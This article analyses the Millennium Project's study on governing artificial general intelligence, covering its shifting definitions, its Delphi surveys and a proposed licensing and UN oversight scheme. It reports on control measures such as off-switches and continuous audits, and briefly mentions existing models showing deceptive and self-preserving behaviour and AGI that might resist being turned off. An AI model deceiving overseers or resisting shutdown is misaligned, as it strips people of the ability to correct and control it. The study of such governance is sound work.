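# The Millennium Project's Definitions of Narrow, General and Super Intelligence, and the Governance Proposals Built on Them

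## The study and its three kinds of AI

The Millennium Project is an independent non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C., that researches possible futures. Jerome C. Glenn, a futurist, co-founded it in 1996 and heads it. It operates largely through Nodes, groups of people and institutions that carry out its work in their own country or region. The Millennium Project (2026) counts more than 70 Nodes and over 4,500 experts who have taken part in its research.

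In December 2022 the Millennium Project announced the first steps of a study on how the world should govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and ability of a human mind. It had received a small unsolicited grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and Glenn had a contract to write a paper on AGI for the European Commission. In Phase 1, funded by the Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation, the Project gathered the views of 55 AI experts on 22 questions. Its *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) reports the results. In Phase 2 a wider panel rated possible regulations and five models of global governance in an online survey, which the Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024)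 covers. For Phase 3 five authors wrote scenarios running to 2035, which the Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* presents as a range from failure to success. A single 169-page report on all three phases came out in August 2026.

Glenn spoke about the study on 27 February 2024 at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City, in a slot that the summit's *Agenda* lists as twenty minutes. According to The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023), the Project was one of the sponsors and Glenn sat on the organising committee.

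### The case for starting early

Glenn bases his argument on how long AGI and its governance might each take to develop. He told the OECD in 2021 that a governance system for AGI might take 10 to 15 years to build, and that AGI might arrive as soon. Glenn (2023) widened both ranges in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper for the European Commission, allowing 10, 20 or more years for a treaty and a body to enforce it and noting that some experts thought AGI possible within 10 to 20. The argument depends only on a fair chance that AGI will arrive before the institutions do if governments wait until it is in sight, not on AGI being likely by any particular date.

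Forecasts for AGI have since shortened. The Millennium Project's Phase 1 press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), warned that advanced systems could come sooner than expected, and by April 2024 the Millennium Project was reporting that many AGI experts thought three to five years possible. Nobody has shortened the estimate for the treaty, and a ten-year process that began in 2023 would end in 2033, well after the dates those experts had in mind. The timelines once left just enough time for a treaty, but they now count against any plan that has to wait for ratification.

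Glenn's second reason for early rules is that he expects AGI's "initial conditions", the rules and design features in place when it first appears, to shape any superintelligence that develops later. He reasons that people can control AGI even if they may be unable to control the superintelligence that grows out of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, the version of the paper that he sent to the United Nations, says that an AGI should, for example, be open to continuous audit, have an off-switch that it cannot disable, copy itself only under human supervision, and keep a log, like a flight recorder, from which people can reconstruct a decision.

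It is less clear how strongly the initial conditions of AGI would shape superintelligence. Glenn writes in one passage that they determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity, but in another that they "determine or at least influence" it. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, since an AGI that can rewrite its own code could presumably rewrite its initial conditions too. Glenn partly concedes this when he insists that audits be continuous, unlike annual financial audits.

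### Six versions of the definitions

The study sorts AI into artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Glenn did not invent the first two classes. Madiega (2023), a European Parliament researcher, wrote in *General-purpose artificial intelligence* that scientists largely share the view that AI divides into narrow and general. The exact wording is the Project's own, and it has changed several times across the 2023 paper, the first two phase reports and three other documents. The first of these is The Millennium Project's *AGI Background*, a briefing sheet from June 2024. The second is the Spanish edition of UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), a May 2025 report by an expert panel that Glenn chaired for the UNCPGA, a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The third is Glenn (2026),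 *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides he prepared for the same council.

| Document | ANI | AGI | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn, paper for the European Commission, February 2023 | Software with a single specific purpose | Human-like reasoning on novel problems; rewrites its code to get smarter; humans set its goals | AGI so advanced that it sets its own goals, independent of human awareness or understanding |
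| The Millennium Project, Phase 1 report, August 2023 | Today's AI, with "more narrow purposes" | General-purpose AI that learns, edits its code and acts autonomously on novel, complex problems, as well as humans or better | AGI independent of humans, with its own purposes, whose intelligence keeps growing beyond that of all humanity |
| The Millennium Project, Phase 2 report, April 2024 | Everything from single-purpose tools to generative AI and frontier models | Nearly the Phase 1 wording | Sets its own goals and acts outside human control and understanding |
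| The Millennium Project, briefing sheet, June 2024 | A "pre-trained tool", including generative AI | More agent than tool; rewrites its code; learns "moment by moment" | Emerges from AGI and sets its own goals, independent of human control |
| UNCPGA panel report, May 2025 | No definition | Equals or exceeds human performance in most cognitive tasks | No definition in the body of the report |
| Glenn, slides, May 2026 | Named only | Three stages: early, mid and later | Beyond human control; might emerge from the interactions of millions of AGI agents |

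The Phase 1 definition of AGI sets six conditions. A system must be general-purpose, learn, edit its own code, act autonomously, deal with novel problems, and do so about as well as humans or better. A system that fails any of these counts as ANI, however capable it is.

The Project treats generality as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. In February 2023 Glenn warned against confusing AGI with "general purpose AI systems", a category in European Union drafts for systems that handle tasks such as speech, images and translation. He placed ChatGPT in a "gray area" between narrow and general, along with Gato, a DeepMind network that could perform 604 different tasks. A few months later the Project defined AGI as a general-purpose AI with certain further abilities, so those abilities have to separate it from narrow AI. By April 2024 the middle category was gone, and the systems in it counted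 as narrow.

Requiring only that a system "learn" excludes almost nothing, since every machine-learning system learns during training. The June 2024 briefing sheet distinguishes more precisely between a narrow tool, which finishes its training before anyone uses it, and an AGI, which continues to learn while in use.

Code-editing matters more in the study than any other condition. In the 2023 paper, an AGI edits its code to improve itself, getting "smarter and smarter, faster and faster than humans". The Phase 2 report gives a milder example, in which an AGI with an objective queries data sources, telephones people and writes itself whatever new capabilities the job requires. An agent that writes itself a tool and then stops does not raise the same worry as one that keeps improving itself without a stopping point. In Glenn's account, this open-ended self-improvement connects AGI to ASI, and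 it is his reason for wanting continuous audits.

In the Phase 2 example, autonomy means choosing how to pursue a goal that someone else has set. The 2023 paper stated explicitly that humans set an AGI's goals. Later versions omit this from the definition of AGI, but they still reserve goal-setting for ASI, which implies that an AGI does not set its own goals.

None of the documents specifies the standard for the last two conditions. A problem may be new to the system or new to everyone, and "human" may mean an average adult or the best living specialist. Glenn saw the problem with using human level as a test and pointed out that narrow systems had already passed it in protein folding, lip reading, chess and Go. Human level therefore distinguishes AGI only when a system reaches it across a broad range of tasks.

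The Millennium Project distinguishes AGI from ANI by what a system can do, but it distinguishes ASI from AGI mainly by who controls the system. Its Phase 1 definition of ASI also includes a requirement that the system outgrow humanity as a whole, which the Phase 2 definition omits. Most people use the term differently. Guy Zidkia, an AI company founder interviewed in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, described superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field and did not mention control. Ben Goertzel, one of the 55 experts in the Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, likewise described ASI there as an intelligence that far exceeds human powers.

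Two consequences follow from the Project's usage. A machine that outthought every human being and still did as it was told would remain an AGI. And nobody operating under these definitions can ask whether people could control an ASI, because the answer is already in the word. Control has to come at the AGI stage or not at all, which is the study's main policy conclusion, and the definition does part of the work of reaching it. (An ASI out of control need not be hostile. Glenn's 2023 paper leaves open whether it would benefit humanity.)

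### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The UNCPGA panel's terms of reference kept the old definition. The futurist David Wood reprinted them in *Governance of the transition to AGI* on his blog, dw2 (2025). They state that there is "no universally accepted definition of AGI", but that most AGI experts agree on a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its code and act autonomously. They add that current AI cannot do these things. The panel's own text dropped code-editing, learning, autonomy and novelty, and kept human-level performance across many tasks. The introduction to the UNCPGA report refers to "most" cognitive tasks, which is much stricter than the "diverse" tasks in its executive summary. The Millennium Project's announcement, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), uses "a broad range of tasks".

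The new wording is closer to general usage, and self-improvement moved from the definition to the report's list of dangers. But removing conditions from a definition can only broaden it. After May 2025, a model could count as AGI under the panel's text and as ANI under the terms of reference in its appendix.

Glenn's slides of May 2026 keep both definitions by dividing AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn remarks that by this definition "some say we have achieved AGI". Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively. He expects it in two to five years and warns that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off. Later AGI is the transition to ASI. In effect, the 2023 definition has become the middle stage, and the slides add an earlier one for systems that have arrived since.

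This is a sensible fix, but it makes the timing of everything the study proposes unclear, since a rule for "AGI" could now take effect at either of two points several years apart.

### AI systems of late 2026

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Both were referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, checked the claim against tests that researchers have proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The evidence it collects can still be checked against the Project's six conditions.

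Astra is clearly general-purpose. OpenAI and outside evaluators have tested it on mathematics, browsing, computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work. It can also handle novel tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If "novel" means new to everyone, the closest evidence is a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. In September 2026 the proof had yet to be independently scrutinised. AGI Society rightly cautions that what several systems do together is not evidence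 about any one of them, and the Project's definition also refers to a single AI.

Astra's results are uneven when judged against human-level performance. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages alone don't show how Astra compares with a person. ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of its levels. Astra seems to meet the "diverse cognitive tasks" part of the definition. Whether it can do "most" of them is harder to judge, partly because nobody has listed the tasks. Agent tests such as these measure autonomy in the sense of pursuing a given objective, and Astra has considerable autonomy in that sense.

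Whether Astra learns in use is harder to judge. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that much of what it learns during a task is held in its retained reasoning, and is lost if the set-up discards that reasoning. This is a kind of learning, but it falls short of a system that "continually" gets smarter.

The remaining condition is that the AI edits its own code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code used to make new models. Whether this meets the condition depends on what "its own" means. A neural network's abilities lie mainly in its weights, the numbers set during training, and the program that runs them is only a small part. A model that improves a training script doesn't change itself. It helps produce a successor, and people decide whether to train and release it. The condition is therefore still unmet on a strict reading, but an agent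 that writes itself a tool partway through a job already meets it on the looser reading of the Phase 2 example.

The strict reading is the more natural one, but a regulator who relied on it could miss what worried Glenn. If a laboratory's models wrote most of the code for each new generation while staff approved every step, progress could accelerate much as it would with a self-editing machine. An inspector who examined the models one at a time would still find none that edits itself.

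A frontier model of late 2026 meets four of the six conditions fairly comfortably and the other two only on generous readings. Strictly, that makes it narrow, though I doubt that anyone who had not read the definitions would call it that. In February 2023 "narrow" meant having a single specific purpose, but by April 2024 it had come to mean "not yet AGI". The first paper's grey area described such models better than the tidier scheme that replaced it. The older sense of "narrow" has persisted, though. SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a press release for Glenn's book on the study, still described current AI as serving limited purposes such as medical diagnosis or report writing. Di Berardo's *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (2026) reports that the Project was still presenting its work in terms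 of ANI, AGI and ASI in October 2026.

According to Di Berardo's summary in *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (2026), Glenn argued in a conversation recorded on 7 July 2026 that there are already signs of emerging ASI and that the time to act in advance may be running out fast. Two months earlier, his slides had put self-rewriting AGI two to five years away, with ASI after it. The two statements are consistent if the signs are early traces of independence, such as the deceptive and self-preserving behaviour that the UNCPGA panel noted in existing models. In that case, independence from human control can begin to appear before a system meets the conditions for AGI, so the three classes are not stages that AI must pass through in order.

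The term "super intelligence" has also acquired a competing official meaning in the United States. On 22 September 2026 President Trump said that US government documents would use it to refer to AI (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of an era. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December Giella found that some federal agencies still wrote "AI" and that the meaning of the new term was still causing confusion. If the usage holds, "super intelligence" in American documents will include the tax-preparation software that Glenn listed in 2023 as an example of ANI, and anyone drafting a treaty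 on superintelligence in the Project's sense will have to explain the difference.

### Whether AGI is a usable term

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a linguist and a sociologist who write against AI hype, objected in 2025 that AGI is too vague a term to govern by. Much in the history above supports their objection. One organisation and a panel under its chief executive produced several materially different definitions in a little over three years, and the executives who announced AGI in September 2026 did not name a definition.

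The usual reply is that a rule made in advance needs a workable trigger, a condition that officials can check and that brings the rule into force, rather than a settled account of what general intelligence is. Policy writers already do roughly this. CFG's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report on European preparedness, adopts a working definition (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work) and then makes its recommendation. The UNCPGA panel came a little closer to proposing triggers. In the extracts that dw2 reprints, it asked for "clear risk tiers" and for "red lines or tripwires" on AGI development, which could in principle operate without agreement on what AGI means.

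I think the reply is sound, but it defends some versions of the definition better than others. Human-level performance in most cognitive tasks is a poor trigger because someone would have to choose the tasks, the people to compare with and the pass mark, and a company near the line would have good reason to dispute all three. Self-modification, the condition the panel dropped, would have been easier to define and enforce once a drafter had said whether it covers weights, software or successors.

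Glenn's 2026 slides include something like a trigger for shutting a system down, which he takes from the chief executive of Microsoft AI. It applies when a system can do all four of these things without human involvement: improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. This is reasonably definite as a rule for emergencies, but Glenn also warns that an unregulated system might be impossible to turn off once it has the first of these abilities. A licence would have to take effect earlier, at the stage he calls early AGI, where the only test is performance in "diverse cognitive tasks".

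## How the experts were consulted

The study's first two phases both gathered opinions in 2023, but from different people and by different methods.

### Phase 1: 22 questions and 55 names

In Phase 1, the Project's steering committee first reviewed journal articles, conference proceedings and online material, then wrote 22 questions in four groups. Three were about the origin of AGI and the paths it might take, three about values, eight about governance and seven about control, and the last was about what else needed attention. The questions ranged from very broad ones, such as how to align an AGI with human values, to narrower ones, such as which enforcement powers a treaty would need or what harm attempts at governance might do.

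The committee chose 55 "AGI experts and thought leaders" and invited them to answer only the questions they preferred. According to the Phase 1 report, The Millennium Project interviewed some of them, received written answers from others, and took the views of the rest from their statements online. The slides for a meeting in Dubai that November, The Millennium Project's *27th Anniversary Planning Committee Meeting* (2023), put the numbers at about 25 people interviewed and another 30 "documented".

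A name on the list therefore doesn't prove that the person took part. The list includes Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but only the entry for OpenAI's Sam Altman mentions a public source (YouTube and the company's blog). The Project's later summaries blur the difference between taking part and having one's public remarks used. In October 2026 Di Berardo still described 55 leaders "responding to 22 core questions", although a remark from a talk or a blog post may bear on one of the questions without having been made in response to it.

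Six of the 55 experts listed are anonymous. Paul Werbos, a retired programme director at the US National Science Foundation, appears both among the experts and on the team that ran the study. The report also includes an answer by ChatGPT to the question about preventing an AGI arms race, printed between those of Geoffrey Hinton and an anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

In answering the first question, on the path from narrow AI to AGI, leading researchers in 2023 disagreed widely about how soon AGI might arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it possible in a few years, "maybe within a decade", and expected progress to speed up if anything. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now expected it in 20 or less and would not rule out five. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley,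 expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI.

Russell also gave the most detailed reasons. He said that language models seemed to lack a coherent picture of the world, and that nobody knew how to make a machine plan at several levels of abstraction at once. DeepMind's Go program could look 50 or 60 moves ahead, but a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond could plan only about 50 milliseconds ahead with the same method. Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived in September 2026, about a third of the way through Russell's first decade.

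The experts disagreed about treaties. Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute wanted the UN General Assembly to authorise a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to deal with the weaponisation of AI. Ben Goertzel expected governments to sign treaties and then ignore them.

Sirkka Heinonen and Paula Pättikangas of the Finland Futures Research Centre presented the Millennium Project's Phase 1 results to a discussion group in September 2023. Members objected that the interviewees were "very heavily male-dominated" and mostly from the United States or China, and wondered whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would have seen things differently. They also asked for an analysis of how the answers varied with the respondents' backgrounds.

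Borrowed statements do little harm to the Project's purpose for Phase 1, which was to get all the issues "on the table". They would be a bigger problem if anyone tried to count opinions, because a different set of people addressed each question.

### How a Delphi survey works

For Phase 2 the Project used a variant of the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In a Delphi study, an organiser sends a questionnaire to a panel, whose members answer anonymously. The organiser then shows them a summary of the group's answers, usually the median and spread, and invites them to answer again. After several rounds, the organiser takes a statistical summary of the last answers as the group's view.

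According to *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), the procedure uses anonymity to limit the influence of dominant people, controlled feedback to cut out irrelevant talk, and a statistical summary to let members go on disagreeing.

In *RT Delphi* (2006), Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described a version of the Delphi method without rounds, now called Real-Time Delphi. Gordon co-founded the Millennium Project and later joined its AGI team. Participants fill in an online questionnaire, and the software updates the group's results as answers arrive. According to the Millennium Project's account of the method, participants who return see their answers beside the group's and may revise or justify their own as often as they like until the survey closes. *BARD* (2020), a paper on a related technique for group reasoning, notes that no facilitator controls the steps.

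This saves a lot of time, and Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study*, judged the information to be as rich as that from a conventional Delphi. But participants see slightly different group results depending on when they join, as Steiner (2026) notes in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*. Steiner, who helped develop a rival platform, suggests hiding the results until a set number of people have answered.

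### Accuracy and the pull of the group

Dalkey tested the original method in 1968 by asking university students to estimate figures they did not know but could reason about, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. After feedback, their answers moved closer together and the group's median moved closer to the truth more often than not, though the average gain was small. Face-to-face discussion tended to make the estimates worse. Agreement within a group was only a weak sign of accuracy on any one question, with a correlation of 0.26 between the spread of the answers and the size of the error.

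Reviewers have since reached similarly modest conclusions. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, cites evidence that Delphi groups forecast better than unstructured ones, but warns that real experts are hard to identify. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) mentions what seems to be the only study of the Delphi method's long-term accuracy, and adds that experts find unprecedented events especially hard to forecast. *Delphi* (2016), Gordon's chapter on the method, counts oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the successes of the 1964 forecast he produced with Helmer at RAND, and controlled fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars among its big misses.

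The best evidence on how the real-time version affects people's answers comes from medicine. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, randomly assigned 222 parents, clinicians and researchers to a real-time or a multi-round survey. Both groups rated the same 92 outcomes that trials of treatments for brain injury in newborns might measure. In the real-time group, 83% completed the survey, while 54% of the multi-round group finished all three rounds. The two groups classified about a quarter of the outcomes differently, though neither accepted anything that the other rejected. Some of that difference would probably arise by chance between any two groups of this size.

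Most real-time participants never changed a score, so the group's influence was weaker than one might fear. Among those who did, its strength depended on when they had joined. The earliest recruits closed roughly 78% of the gap between their first score and the group's final average, and the last recruits closed all of it. They may have learned from other people's answers or simply gone along with them, and the trial had no correct answers that could help tell which. Quirke and colleagues count the closer agreement among people who changed their scores as an advantage of the real-time method, but it is an advantage only if the group is moving toward the correct answer.

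Dalkey's experiments all concerned facts, and he called the validity of Delphi "much more obscure" when a panel makes value judgements. This difficulty applies to the AGI study because its Phase 2 panel judged which rules a governance system should have and how well institutions that do not exist would work. Dalkey proposed some indirect checks, one of which was whether two similar panels would arrive at similar answers. Phase 2 had only one panel, so nobody can apply that check.

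### The Phase 2 survey

The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (Di Berardo, 2023) invited AGI specialists, international lawyers, ethicists, social scientists, futurists and politicians, especially those who would be writing national regulations. Participants could skip any question, and the Project attached no names to answers unless people signed their comments. The invitation's definition of AGI did not mention code editing or autonomy, which the published report's definition includes.

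The Millennium Project reports 2,109 answers, some numerical and some written. Of the participants who stated a gender, 76% were male. Europe accounted for 39% of the panel, North America for 22%, Latin America for 19%, Asia for 17% and Africa for 3%.

The size of the panel depends on which of the Project's numbers one uses.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 338 | People who signed in, from 65 countries |
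| 229 | People who gave at least one answer, according to the Phase 2 report |
| 225 | The 338 minus the 113 who, according to the same report, gave no answer |
| 179 to 190 | People who rated each of the five models of global governance |

The 229 and the 113 add up to 342, so at least one of the report's figures is wrong by a few people, which is a trivial error. The Project's current description of the panel as "225 experts from 65 countries" is also faulty, because it combines the number of people who answered with the number of countries from which people signed in, and some of those countries may have supplied only onlookers. The regional shares also seem to include people who only signed in, since they fit a total of 306 people almost exactly (118 from Europe and nine from Africa, for example), far more than the number who answered anything.

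Participants scored 41 possible requirements out of 10, and the report gives the percentage who chose 9 or 10. They rated the effectiveness of the five global models as very high, high, 50/50, low or very low. For each model, the report gives the number of people who chose each rating, so readers can see opposition as well as support.

For the 41 requirements, readers cannot tell how participants who did not give an item 9 or 10 scored it. If 40% gave it 9 or 10, the other 60% might have given it 8 or 1. The report also omits how many people scored these items. The survey's 12 numbered questions drew 2,109 answers, an average of about 176 each. That is close to the turnout for the models, so a similar number of people probably scored the requirements.

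Participants also used the scores in different ways. One liked the idea of putting governance software inside AGIs but gave it only a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave an item a 10 mainly to make discussion of it more likely. The published percentages combine both scores as if they measured the same thing.

### What the panel can show

The Project's Nodes and other contacts recruited the panel. Delphi organisers do not normally draw random samples, and *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of medical practice, notes that they do not claim their studies are statistically representative. A percentage from Phase 2 therefore describes only the people who answered, not AGI experts in general.

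The printed list of participants shows the effect of recruiting through networks. Twelve participants gave an address in Sofia, and the head of the Bulgarian Node was on the study team. Only four gave an address in Africa. Five worked for LKS, a Spanish company, and many others were professional futurists.

Glenn, Gordon, José Cordeiro and Zhouying Jin, four of the nine members of the study team, also took part in their own survey. Four people among about 180 can move a percentage by only about two points, though their participation looks bad. The organisers had far more influence through the questionnaire, which they wrote. Four of its six sets of items asked what a UN AGI Agency should include or require when it certified national licences. Participants who thought the agency a mistake could give low scores or leave a comment, but no item offered an alternative to it. One participant complained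 of "unwarranted assumptions" behind some of the proposals. The questions on global models were fairer, because participants could rate each model very low and then describe one of their own.

The Millennium Project reasonably answers the complaint that few of the panel were AGI specialists by arguing that trusted global governance will also need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists. A diplomat probably knows better than a machine-learning engineer whether states would admit inspectors. Dalkey's experiments also offer some support, since he saw no great loss in including less knowledgeable people, who tended to improve more after feedback.

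The argument justifies the panel the Project set out to recruit, but the published list does not show that it succeeded. Two people are listed as international lawyers, one gives the Icelandic parliament as an affiliation, and nobody gives a foreign ministry. The report also does not break down the answers by profession, as the Finnish group had asked after Phase 1, so readers cannot check whether the lawyers agreed with the futurists.

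*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a Delphi can establish that qualified people agree on a measure, but not that the measure works. It recommends deciding in advance what will count as consensus, as the medical trial did. In that trial, an outcome could qualify if at least 70% of participants scored it 7 or more out of 9 and fewer than 15% scored it 3 or less. The Phase 2 report sets no such threshold, so readers have to decide how much support is enough.

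The ratings are more useful for comparing this panel's views of the proposals than for showing that experts support any of them. The written comments are useful too, because an objection can be good however few people share it. For example, one participant who approved of continuous audits in principle asked which organisation would be impartial enough to carry them out.

### The social-coherence survey of 2026

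The Project is now using the method again to study how AGI might affect social coherence by 2035. It defines a coherent world as one with enough of a common narrative that people feel they belong to the same humanity, without having to be alike. Di Berardo (2026) announced in *Deadline extended* on 4 December that the survey would stay open until 31 December. Existing participants can return to read the panel's latest responses and revise their own.

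This time, prospective participants must send Glenn a paragraph about their work in the field, which gives the Project some way to check their expertise. Recruitment still favours futurists and people who study AGI or its social effects.

The order of work has changed. The Project will turn the results into scenarios and send them to the heads of its Nodes for national workshops. Participants will recommend strategies, and further Real-Time Delphi panels will assess how effective those strategies might be. If the Project keeps to this plan, the later panels will rate strategies that people outside the central team helped to write.

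## The proposed licensing system and five global models

The Phase 2 report makes separate recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users. Together they describe a licensing system for non-military AGI. Governments would issue developers national AGI licences conditional on continuing checks, and a new UN AGI Agency would certify their licensing procedures.

### How an AGI would get a licence and keep it

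Under The Millennium Project's proposed licensing system, a company would have to design its AGI so that it cannot operate its own power switch, and include software that pauses it when it does something unexpected. Auditors would check the training material for bias. In a first audit, the company would then have to prove that the AGI is safe and aligned with recognised values, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD.

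The government bases its licence on an independent audit of these features. It also verifies the company's security and staff vetting, sets criteria for when the AGI may act without asking a human, and passes liability laws.

The UN AGI Agency's exact role is unclear. Most of the report describes it as certifying each country's licensing procedure, but one requirement refers to "UN certification of a national license", which suggests that it would approve every system. Certifying procedures would take far fewer staff and intrude less on governments than approving every system, but a lax regulator could license a dangerous AGI under a procedure that had passed certification.

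Once the AGI is running, audit software embedded in it reports continuously to the national regulator, which is linked to the UN agency. Authorised third parties make unannounced inspections, and the city, as the user, keeps a flight-recorder log of how it uses the AGI. If the company repeatedly commits serious violations, the authorities can intercept its chip deliveries and regulate its electricity. In his 2023 paper, Glenn imagined a faster remedy, a treaty allowing Interpol to freeze any AGI that had no licence, or that failed an audit and kept running.

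One participant pointed to aviation as a similar system, where each country licenses and inspects under UN coordination. Another preferred the pharmaceutical model, in which a producer tests its product's effects, reports the results and can lose its licence if harm appears later.

Glenn (2026) wrote in a January essay that licensing and a UN agency must be in place "before AGI is released on the Internet". But he also says the danger begins when a system can rewrite itself, and a laboratory could run such a system privately for months before releasing it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from an unreleased model. A licence required only at release could therefore come too late. Drug regulators deal with this problem by requiring permission for human trials as well as for sale, and an AGI licence would need a similar early stage.

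### The 41 requirements

The percentages below are the shares of the panel who gave each proposed requirement 9 or 10 out of 10.

| Function | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | AGI cannot disable the human off-switch or prevent intervention (75%); people and automatic systems can turn it off when it breaks rules (70%); it cannot operate its own or other AGIs' power switches (66%); proof of automatic shutdown (65%); built-in software pauses it after unexpected actions (55%) |
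| Honesty and treatment of people | Identifies itself as AI (74%); no subliminal or psychological manipulation (68%); no changes to historical records (66%); labels its output (60%); safeguards against deepfakes and disinformation (52%); supports human development (51%) |
| Security | No operation or changes by unauthorised people or machines (73%); secure infrastructure and staff vetting (59%) |
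| Conditions for a licence | Proof of safety (57%); proof of alignment with international principles (50%); audit of training material (49%); clear liability laws (40%); national licensing procedures (39%) |
| Judgement and autonomy | Asimov's three laws of robotics (60%); criteria for acting alone or asking humans (52%); ability to tell how people act from how they should act (45%); ability to explain requested actions (41%); human supervision of self-improvement and self-replication (41%); self-reflection and compassion (29%) |
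| Checks after licensing | Unannounced inspections (47%); certified national procedures with continuous audits (44%); random UN access to code (40%); independent monitoring body (38%); user logs (33%); UN governance software in every AGI (33%); embedded real-time auditing linked to governments (29%) |
| International powers and design | Deterring arms races (66%); experts and ethicists in management (60%); early warning of ASI (59%); compliance with a UN convention (57%); ability to adapt (56%); clear distinction between AGI and ANI governance (49%); covering centralised and decentralised AGI (47%); protocols between AGIs (39%); control of offenders' chips and electricity (38%); lessons from arms-control treaties (28%) |

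More than half the panel gave top scores to 21 of the 41 items. The panel mainly supported limits on what an AGI may do, and gave much less support to ways of checking that it follows them. Every shutdown requirement got top scores from at least 55% of the panel, while no check after licensing got them from more than 47%. One participant explained the preference by saying that rules applying strictly to the AGI were clearer, and that building limits into the machine seemed more realistic.

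Respondents showed limited enthusiasm for two measures central to the licensing scheme, though not necessarily rejection. Only 29% gave a 9 or 10 to embedded auditing, which regulators would use to detect changes in a licensed AGI. National licensing, on which the rest of the scheme depends, received a 9 or 10 from 39%. The Project's summary still recommends both measures.

Fifty-five percent of participants gave top scores to audit software that pauses an AGI and triggers an investigation, so they do not seem to have disliked audit software as such. Support was lower for software that would connect the AGI to governments or carry UN rules. One participant thought real-time monitoring was possible in totalitarian countries but very difficult in democracies. Another wanted it to be voluntary, because it would do little to restrain people who ignore laws and treaties. A supporter compared it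 to the governor on an engine, which keeps the engine from running out of control.

In Phase 1, Ben Goertzel told The Millennium Project that continuous auditing was a technical problem but not an incredibly hard one, and that his company TrueAGI was working on it. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, wanted auditors to examine how people use a system rather than restrict research, since research might show how to align the system. Her approach suits a chatbot better than an AGI that could rewrite itself in the laboratory. Neither expert addresses the political question of who receives the data.

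Human supervision of self-improvement also scored surprisingly low, at 41%, given that self-improvement is the study's main concern. The item combined self-improvement with self-replication, and one participant suggested separating them.

The survey item on learning from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties received the lowest score. Irakli Beridze, of the UN's crime and justice research institute, had recommended studying all three treaties in Phase 1 because they govern technologies with both peaceful and military uses, though he warned that each had major drawbacks as a model for AI. The item was badly worded, since the biological weapons treaty has no formal verification system.

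A participant commenting on the proposed UN agency gave a better reason for doubt, saying that inspectors had struggled even with weapons they could physically examine and that AGI would be much harder. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) are more hopeful in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, arguing that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants, so it is a useful precedent for a technology that companies are building, though less useful for finding a copy of a program.

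### Five models of global governance

The panel also rated how effective five international arrangements would be. The Project ranked them by the share of participants who chose "high" or "very high", but it added rounded percentages, which made two totals one percentage point too high. The table shows the shares recalculated from the number of people who chose each rating, and the difference between the combined "high" and "very high" share and the combined "low" and "very low" share.

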